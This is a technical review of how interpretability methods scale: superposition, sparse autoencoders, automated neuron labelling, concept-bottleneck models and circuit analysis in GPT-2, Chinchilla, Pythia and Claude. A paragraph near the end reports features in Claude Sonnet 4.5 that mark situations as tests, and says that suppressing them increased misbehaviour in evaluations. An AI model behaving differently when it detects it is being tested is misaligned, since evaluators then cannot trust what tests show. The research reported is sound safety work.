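In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that a network's code and training process may be far easier to understand than the trained network, and they suspect the same of brains. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training, its millions of weights contain what it has learned about the objects. Lindsay quotes them as saying that many current approaches may be "rather transparently unable to deliver the results neuroscientists are looking for".

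The addition network shows that some trained networks have a short description, and that the training recipe can reveal little about it. Researchers had trained networks on modular addition before Nanda's team worked out the algorithm, but they could not tell from the design, learning rule and data that the network would add angles. The recipe also doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use. A study by He and colleagues found that each neuron's random starting weights largely determine which frequency becomes dominant in it. Someone with only the recipe could find out what happens when a neuron is silenced by training and testing a copy, but this would simulate the network without interpreting it.

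The chip and the addition network may be unusually favourable cases, though, because engineers built the chip from modules and addition follows a rule. Many things that a network has to learn follow no rule. A list of countries and their capitals, for example, can't be shortened much, and a complete account of a network that stores it has to include the list. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is much stronger for information of this kind. Lindsay replies that some description shorter than a full list of weights and activity should still be possible, and that repeated failure to find one would itself be worth knowing.

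Nanda's network switched from one kind of solution to another during training while keeping the same 227,000 parameters. After 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised about 3,800 separate answers, a solution that Nanda and colleagues expected to be spread across all the frequencies. After 14,000 passes, it was adding angles using five frequencies.

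## Explaining single units and features as models grow

A language model carries out many tasks, unlike the addition network, which carried out one task with one rule, so researchers usually begin with the model's parts. They find out what makes a neuron active, write a short description, and check whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs. A larger model has more parts to describe, but researchers disagree about whether each part is also harder to describe.

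### Olah's curve

Chris Olah conjectured that interpretability falls and then rises as models get stronger. When readers debated this in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah replied that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He also listed the observations behind it, all from networks that classify images. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, because each digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Adding one hidden layer makes it very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, has quite a few neurons that make sense to people, and InceptionV1 seemed even clearer.

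Olah described these observations as qualitative and unsystematic. They also concern a network's strength rather than its size. InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which he found easier to interpret than AlexNet, is more accurate but has only about a ninth as many parameters (6.8 million, compared with about 60 million).

He offered several explanations besides the idea that weaker networks form confused abstractions. A network trained on an easy dataset may learn quirks of individual images that nobody would recognise as concepts. Later networks may pack fewer features into each neuron, or the pattern may be specific to vision. He thought the packing of features into neurons was the main influence on interpretability in language models.

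Another commenter, who had found a small modular addition network very clean, guessed that the type of input matters. Words and whole numbers are separate symbols, which may suit neat algorithms, whereas an image network first has to turn pixels into something usable. One reader suggested measuring how many of a model's abilities people can explain, rather than what share. If researchers can explain nine of a tiny model's ten abilities and a hundred of a large model's ten thousand, the share falls from 90 percent to 1 percent, but the number is about eleven times higher.

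### A test with human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran an experiment rather than relying on such impressions. They compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet to one with 89 million parameters. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They picked 84 units at random from each network and recruited people online to judge them.

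For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In the easiest version, the new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. People were right about 80 percent of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did somewhat worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network. They also did no better on networks that were trained on more images or were more accurate.

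The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme photographs. People gave far fewer correct answers, even when the photographs were at the 99th percentile of a unit's activity. When the explanatory images were generated by a program to activate the unit as strongly as possible, people did little better than chance. They had learned to recognise what activated the unit most, but could not predict its more ordinary responses.

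The largest network in the study had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all nine are far smaller than current language models. In later work, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the human judges with an automatic measure and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, the opposite of what the rising part of Olah's curve predicts. But accuracy is only loosely related to size, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet show.

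Human judges are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 350,000 neurons of the 7-billion-parameter language model would cost $1.25 million.

### Several features in one neuron

The experiment assumed that each feature has a unit of its own. A network can instead store features in superposition, with each feature represented by a direction in the activity of many neurons. Suppose two neurons store three features in the directions

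(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The directions of the three features are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so someone who looks only at that neuron cannot describe it in terms of one feature.

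*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey on attention, reports the hypothesis that superposition is more severe in larger models because they store more features. Zimmermann's team had begun with the opposite possibility, that a larger model can give more features their own units. Olah also mentioned cases where a network with more neurons may store fewer features in superposition.

A rough calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d. If s other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with the feature being read add up to an error of about

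√(s/d)

GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers (its width), and the 7-billion-parameter model uses 4,096. With 50 other features active, the error is about 0.26 in the small model and 0.11 in the large one. The large model reaches the small model's error only when about 270 other features are active. Features therefore get harder to separate in a larger model only if the number active at once grows faster than the width. The total number of stored features matters less, although a larger collection includes more directions that happen to resemble the current activity.

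This calculation is about reading features, but single neurons may still become harder to describe as a model grows. If the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, the average neuron has to help represent more features.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

To train a sparse autoencoder to find these directions, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and collect its activity at one layer. For each token, this activity is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder first computes how active each feature in its dictionary is:

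fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the list by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The list eᵢ detects the feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b and c are adjustable constants. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its strength. In the example with two neurons, a dictionary with the three correct directions would turn the activity (−0.5, 0.87) into the feature values 0, 1 and 0, and rebuild the activity exactly from them. A person could then describe each of the three features separately, although no single neuron has a simple description.

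In 2023, researchers at Anthropic recovered understandable features from a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activity.

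Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features.

Templeton and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders can find understandable features in a large commercial model. Their study can't show how the difficulty changes with model size, because all three autoencoders were trained on the same model and Anthropic has not published that model's parameter count.

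### What larger models require

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared models of different sizes in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They kept only the k most active features for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added.

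This is fairly direct evidence that larger models are harder to break down into features. However, fixing k at 32 may exaggerate the effect. If a larger model uses more features at once, 32 of them will describe a smaller part of its activity, even if each one is perfectly clear.

For GPT-4, the team also worked out how the error depends on the number of features, n. With k at 32, their formula comes to about

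error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activity. A dictionary of 131,000 features leaves an error of about 0.42, and one with 16 million leaves about 0.30. Halving the part of the error that depends on n takes about 70 times as many features. No dictionary gets below 0.20 unless k is raised, and with k at 128 that limit is still about 0.18.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may come from noise in the activity or from structure that a sum of features cannot capture. They fitted the formula at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines whether the formula changes systematically from layer to layer.

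Larger dictionaries need more training data and more work per token. For GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. If the work per token is proportional to n, total computation grows as n^1.65, so ten times as many features take about 45 times as much computation. Extra data may also be less useful than expected from its quantity. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) uses a method from research on training language models with repeated text to estimate how the variety of a model's activity and the width of the dictionary together affect training.

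The team's largest dictionary had 16 million features, of which only 7 percent were dead, thanks to better training methods. When they replaced GPT-4's activity at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation, so the dictionary leaves out much of what GPT-4 uses to predict text. By an older measure, the same dictionary recovers 98.2 percent of the performance lost when the layer's activity is set to zero. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

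Low reconstruction error is also a poor goal by itself. With an unlimited dictionary and k set to 1, an autoencoder could reconstruct activity perfectly by giving every possible pattern its own feature, but those features would not explain anything about the network.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, shows this trade-off. It compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. The larger dictionaries generally reconstructed the model's behaviour better, and automatic tests rated their individual features as easier to interpret. But most of the larger dictionaries did worse on absorption, a fault in which a broad feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for lions. Someone who relied on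 the description "begins with L" would then wrongly expect the feature to activate on "lion".

Switching off a fixed number of features was also less effective at removing an unwanted association from a classifier with most of the larger dictionaries. The developers suspect that one concept had split into many features, so switching off a few no longer removed it. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad features along with more specific ones, largely avoided both problems, so the effect of dictionary size depends partly on the training method. But these tests changed the size of the dictionary, and they don't show that a larger language model would have the same effects.

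### Labels written by language models

A dictionary with millions of features still needs millions of descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and picked the 20 that activated a neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these pieces with the neuron's activity at each token, and it wrote a short description of the neuron. A separate copy of GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activity at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a perfect description would score 1.

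This method replaces human work with computing, and the same program can describe any number of neurons. But most of the descriptions were poor. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of these well-described neurons are not very interesting.

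The scores fell steeply when Bills's team applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Using a more capable model to write the descriptions raised the scores, but, at least in these experiments, too slowly to offset the decline from increasing model size.

Superposition may account for some of the low scores. At layer 10, neurons scored 0.147 on average. When the researchers searched for directions in the layer's activity that were easy to describe, those directions averaged 0.718. Both averages come from an easier version of the test, which includes the texts that most activate the neuron or direction. Because the researchers chose directions that were easy to describe, the result shows that some clear directions exist, but not that they make up most of the layer's activity.

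A wrong description can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers all the cases where the neuron is active, although it also covers many where the neuron is inactive. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

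*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active for all the texts that fit its description and no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity affected the model in the way the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates in the first test and little or no success in the second.

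### Testing features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton's team checked four features more thoroughly, choosing ones that were easy to interpret. They had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, rate from 0 to 3 how well each feature's description matched the text that activated it, using about 1,000 examples per feature. The matches were very good when a feature was strongly active and worse when it was weakly active. The team also found it hard to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, a failure that absorption can cause.

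To test what the features do, the researchers set them to artificially high or low values (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, version posted in 2026). One feature became active at a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not at the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors. When the researchers raised this feature on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given.

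The feature's description therefore predicted what happened when the researchers changed the feature, which is much stronger evidence than a match with examples. Other features were similarly abstract. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. The features found earlier in the one-layer transformer were much shallower. Many just predicted common nouns in a general context, such as biological terms after "the" in a text on biology.

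This contrast fits the rising part of Olah's curve, since the larger model has concepts a person would recognise and the smaller one mostly has fragments. The comparison is only anecdotal, though. The two models differ in training as well as size, and the researchers looked for sophisticated features in the larger one.

Larger models may therefore have clearer individual features but need far more of them for a complete description. Templeton's team also found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to contain a dedicated feature for it. If a larger model represents a greater number of rare concepts, a dictionary of fixed size will miss more of them, even if the features it does contain are easy to understand.

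### A model with concepts built in

Guide Labs, which sells interpretable language models, chooses many of the features in advance instead of searching for them. Its post *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents its results as evidence against the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The full account is in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

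The company first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to mark which ones appear in each passage of the training text. It then placed a concept module between the last layer of the transformer and the step that chooses words. The module receives the transformer's list of numbers, h, and estimates how active each concept is. It has the named concepts from the company's list and, in the 8-billion-parameter model, three times as many unnamed ones, which the model forms during training. The module turns h into the sum

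h = k + u + ε

where k is the part made up of named concepts, u is the part made up of unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into three contributions. For instance, a word with a score of 6 might get 3 points from named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. A user can see which concepts raised the score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

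The transformer and the module are trained together to predict text, detect the named concepts, leave little in the remainder, and keep the named and unnamed parts from duplicating each other.

Madsen and colleagues used four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss measures how far the module's estimates of which named concepts are present differ from the labels on text it did not train on.
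- Concept independence loss measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts vary together. It is zero if they have no linear relationship.
- Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example above it is 5/6, or 0.83.
- Known concept alignment compares a concept's name and description with the words it raises most. A language model rates the match from 1 to 5.

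The team trained two types of model, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in missing words a block at a time. Training computation varied by three orders of magnitude, and all four measures improved with more computation in both types.

### Separating parameters from data

More computation can mean a larger model, more training text or both. The computation is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

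where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With the same budget, a laboratory can train a 1-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens or a 2-billion-parameter model on 40 billion. To separate the two effects, Madsen's team fitted each measure with

m = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

Here e is the value the measure approaches as both P and D grow. α controls how quickly the effect of extra parameters runs out, and β does the same for data. A and B set the sizes of the two effects. This formula accounted for 62 to 94 percent of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75 percent for a formula that used only total computation.

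Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters. For the same amount of computation, a larger model trained on less text detected concepts more accurately and kept the two parts more separate. Alignment with the concepts' names improved mainly with data, and parameter count had almost no effect on it in next-word prediction models. Concept contribution depended on both parameters and data. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, while more text makes each concept's meaning clearer.

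Some of the improvement that seems to come from scale is due to longer training. A larger model trained on the same text would probably not have concepts that fit their human names much better.

### The 8-billion-parameter test

The team used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens to fill in missing words.

| Measure | Better when | Prediction from computation | Prediction from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
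|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs says that three measures were close to their predictions and that independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the predictions based on total computation. But the formula based on parameters and data had fit the smaller models better, and it predicted an independence loss of 0.62, while the actual value was two and a half times as high. The trend may still be real, but the formulas do not yet predict this measure reliably.

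The match in concept loss to three decimal places does not show that the module detects concepts accurately, because the loss is an average over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If ten were present, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of about 0.0028. Small differences between low losses can therefore matter a great deal.

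The concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a high value also doesn't mean that people can understand most of a prediction. A model could have a contribution of 0.876 and get most of it from concepts that nobody has described. The team could have made the contribution exactly 1 by removing the remainder, but they kept the remainder because the model was less capable without it.

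The smallest models may make the improvement look larger than it is. The list of concepts stayed the same at every size, so the module holds about 89 percent of the model's parameters at 10 million parameters and about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list puts the smallest models at a disadvantage in predicting text. Those models may also have more trouble keeping 33,000 concepts apart, because their lists of numbers are shorter.

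The work does show that a large model can have concepts built in without becoming much less useful. According to the company, Steerling-8B's average performance on standard tests is within about 10 percent of that of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the company has a commercial interest in these results, and its measures test how well its own module works, so they do not apply to an ordinary language model, which has no such module or fixed list of concepts.

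The fixed list is also the main reason the results don't contradict those from GPT-4. Guide Labs gave larger models more room for the same 33,000 named concepts, whereas an ordinary model can learn more concepts as it grows. Lengthening the list as the model grows would make the two cases more similar and test whether larger models still keep their concepts apart.

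## Tracing circuits as models grow

A dictionary of features shows what a model represents, but not how the features lead to an answer. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out one task. They usually first find the components that matter, then work out what each one does. A larger model has more components to search, but the resulting explanation need not be longer.

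### Ablation and patching

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off by replacing its output. Zero is a crude replacement. If one of a head's output numbers always lies between 9 and 11, later layers have only received values near 10, and a zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Mean ablation inserts the average output instead, which keeps what is the same for every input and removes what differs between inputs.

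Patching copies activity from one run of a model into another run. Suppose a model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second half begins "Mary gave" instead, the model continues with "John". Researchers save the output of one attention head from the second run and insert it at the same place in the first. If the model now favours "John", the head carries information that helps choose the name.

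The inserted activity also changes every later component that depends on it, so this test cannot distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that affects it through other heads. Path patching separates these effects by sending the inserted activity only along chosen connections.

### Twenty-six heads for one task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task called indirect object identification. A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's score was higher by an average of 3.56, and a gap of that size makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name. *Reading Task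 Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because it uses a stricter score.

Wang's team used path patching to work backwards from the answer and found three heads in the later layers that directly raised the score of the correct name. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. When the researchers fed other names through these heads, the right name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

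The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, which reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from a repeated token to whatever followed it the first time, using information that previous-token heads pass from each token to the next.

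The last two of the seven classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. The researchers discovered the backup name movers only when they ablated all three name movers at once and the score difference fell by just 5 percent. Eight other heads had taken over the copying. Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

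With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the original score difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score, so this measure cannot show whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues added a stricter test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both did equally badly. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the two scores differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score difference of 3.56. Something outside the circuit must therefore contribute to the task.

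The explanation did predict a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should make it favor the wrong name more often. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary's good day, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the blocks of artificial neurons. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

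### How the search grows

Testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 ablations per sentence. Testing every possible set of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ ablations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion sets per second, that would take roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years.

As models grow, the number of possible sets of heads increases far faster than the number of heads. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. It has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only 36 times as many heads. If the computation needed for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, testing every head once takes about 20,000 times as much computation in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small. A large laboratory can do that, but it cannot test every possible set of Chinchilla's heads, because the number of sets has 1,542 digits. *Mechanistic Interpretability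 for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists this combinatorial explosion among the limits of patching.

Even the single tests have a cheaper substitute. Training software can calculate the slope of the model's score with respect to every component's activity at once, which shows how much a tiny change to each would matter. Attribution patching uses this to estimate the effect of a larger change:

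change in score ≈ (patched activity − original activity) × slope

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that this takes the same number of runs whatever the model's size, whereas ordinary patching needs more runs as the model grows.

The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a − 1) and patching would raise a from 0 to 2. The neuron's output would rise from 0 to 1, but the formula predicts no change because the slope at a = 0 is zero. Averaging the slope over many points between 0 and 2 gives 0.5, which yields the correct change of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Tigges and colleagues used a version with this kind of averaging, which is more reliable than using a single slope but less accurate than patching every component.

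### Worst cases

A search can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route across a country without trying every route. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks like the neuron blocks inside a transformer. One of their problems is to find a set of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for a given input.

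They proved that this problem is NP-hard. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is false, no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, n, such as n² or n³. Even for a network of 50 neurons, n² is only 2,500, whereas an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not remove the difficulty, because no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look accurate on researchers' test sentences but fail on other inputs.

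An easier goal is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which may contain unnecessary neurons but includes at least one whose removal is known to break it. One way is to remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before that step form a working circuit, and removing the last one broke it. A network of 1,000 neurons needs at most 1,000 runs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that current automatic methods often give useful results because they solve this easier problem.

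They also found an efficient way to check whether a behaviour persists when they remove any combination of neurons from a small chosen group. The number of runs depends on the size of the group, not the network, and a group of ten has only 1,024 subsets.

A proof of NP-hardness shows that some networks are hard to analyse, but the networks people train may be easier. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve large cases of satisfiability, another NP-hard problem, because real designs have structure that software can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too. For example, Wang's team could work backwards through GPT-2 small because only a few heads had a large direct effect on the answer.

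Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it, since different methods often find different circuits for the same task. That evidence is not very strong, because poor methods would also disagree about networks that are easy to analyse. Their proofs also concern only the search for a circuit. Working out what its parts do is a separate problem, which proved harder in the first very large model researchers tried.

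### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for the circuit that Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions. Smaller models of the same family lacked this skill, so the behaviour could be studied only in a large one. When asked for the letter of the right answer, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 percent, no better than guessing among four options, while Chinchilla scored 68 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32 percent when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead, so it seemed able to pick out some right answers that it could not match to a letter.

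Finding the last part of the circuit was fairly easy. A letter's final score is the sum of contributions from every head and neuron block, divided by a number that sets the overall scale. The researchers could therefore calculate all the direct contributions from one run per question, without ablating anything. Of the 5,200 heads and blocks, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the contributions that favoured the right letter. Patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

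Some of the 32 heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. Earlier "content gatherer" heads seem to determine which letter these heads copy, by moving information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The signals that direct the letter heads' attention can be compressed to three dimensions without reducing the heads' performance. In this space, the four letters lie at the corners of a tetrahedron.

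Lieberum and colleagues then proposed that the three dimensions represent position in the list, such as "first item" or "second item". If this were the whole explanation, replacing A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P should make no difference. With random letters, however, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to use both general information about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. A test with numbers as labels revealed little because the model itself did badly.

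The researchers had trouble describing what these heads represent, but Chinchilla's size was not the main obstacle to finding them. Descriptions can be just as hard to settle in a small network, as the disputes about modular addition show. The researchers also traced only the end of the circuit in detail and left out how the model retrieves the facts.

### The same circuit at different sizes

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and training data. They studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training, each time identifying the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80 percent of the full model's performance. They used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*").

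All the models with 160 million parameters or more solved the indirect object task in much the same way as GPT-2 small. Earlier heads detected the repeated name, S-inhibition heads directed the name movers, and the name movers copied the right name. One small difference was that the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Another was that heads that lower the score of repeated words helped the Pythia models reach the right answer, while similar heads in GPT-2 small worked against it.

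Larger models tended to use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for both the indirect object task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for a task about dates, and 0.6 for one about pronouns. A correlation of 0.72 means model size accounts for about half of the variation in circuit size. Few models were tested, and the correlations do not show how steeply circuit size increases with model size.

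A circuit with more heads doesn't necessarily take longer to explain. If a model has ten name movers instead of three, the explanation "these heads copy the name they attend to" still covers them, as long as they all do the same thing. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to find all ten.

Training also changes which components a circuit uses. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped acting as a name mover after 30 billion tokens of text and other heads took its place, but the three-step method stayed the same. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer, which makes their circuits easier to follow over time.

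These results support studying a small model first, but only for tasks that a small model can do. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. They also did not search for circuits in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because of the compute required.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and neuron blocks are coarse units, and a single block may take part in thousands of unrelated computations. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers began to trace circuits made of features instead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model" in which cross-layer transcoders replace the neuron blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output rather than reconstruct its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer.

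For each prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns from the original model's run and add a correction wherever the transcoders' predictions are wrong. One feature's effect on another then equals the first feature's activity times a fixed weight. They draw the features as points and the effects as arrows, and delete the weak ones. The resulting attribution graph shows how the words of one prompt lead to the next word.

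The team developed the method on an 18-layer model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That intervention is better evidence than the graph alone because it was performed on the original model, while the graph describes the replacement model.

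Anthropic's researchers found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mostly from those successes, and Anthropic acknowledges that even these show only part of what happens when Claude responds. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph covers only one prompt, so explaining a general behaviour requires many graphs. The one-quarter success rate comes from one model and one version of the method, so it cannot show whether larger models are harder to trace.

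The original graphs also did not explain why a head attends to one word and not another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run. Anthropic's researchers later extended it to trace attention back to pairs of features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues started from attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. Many features, each active for a certain range of line lengths, were points along a single curve. A description of the curve, and of how attention heads compare positions on it, was shorter than a list of the features and their connections. As with multiplication on a clock, much of the apparent complexity came from the units the researchers had chosen.

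Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model released in September 2025, relied more on single features than on complete circuits. The researchers found features that represent a situation as a test or as artificial, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often in certain tests. With experiments like this, researchers can answer a specific question about a very large model without tracing a whole computation.

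### Counting ablations in Pythia and Qwen

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's attention design predicts better than its parameter count how easily researchers can locate its circuits. He compared three Pythia models with three from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The six models range from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters.

The two families differ in how their attention heads work. A head weights each earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, the current token's query and the earlier token's key. It then copies content, called values, from the earlier tokens. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Most commercial models use this or a similar arrangement.

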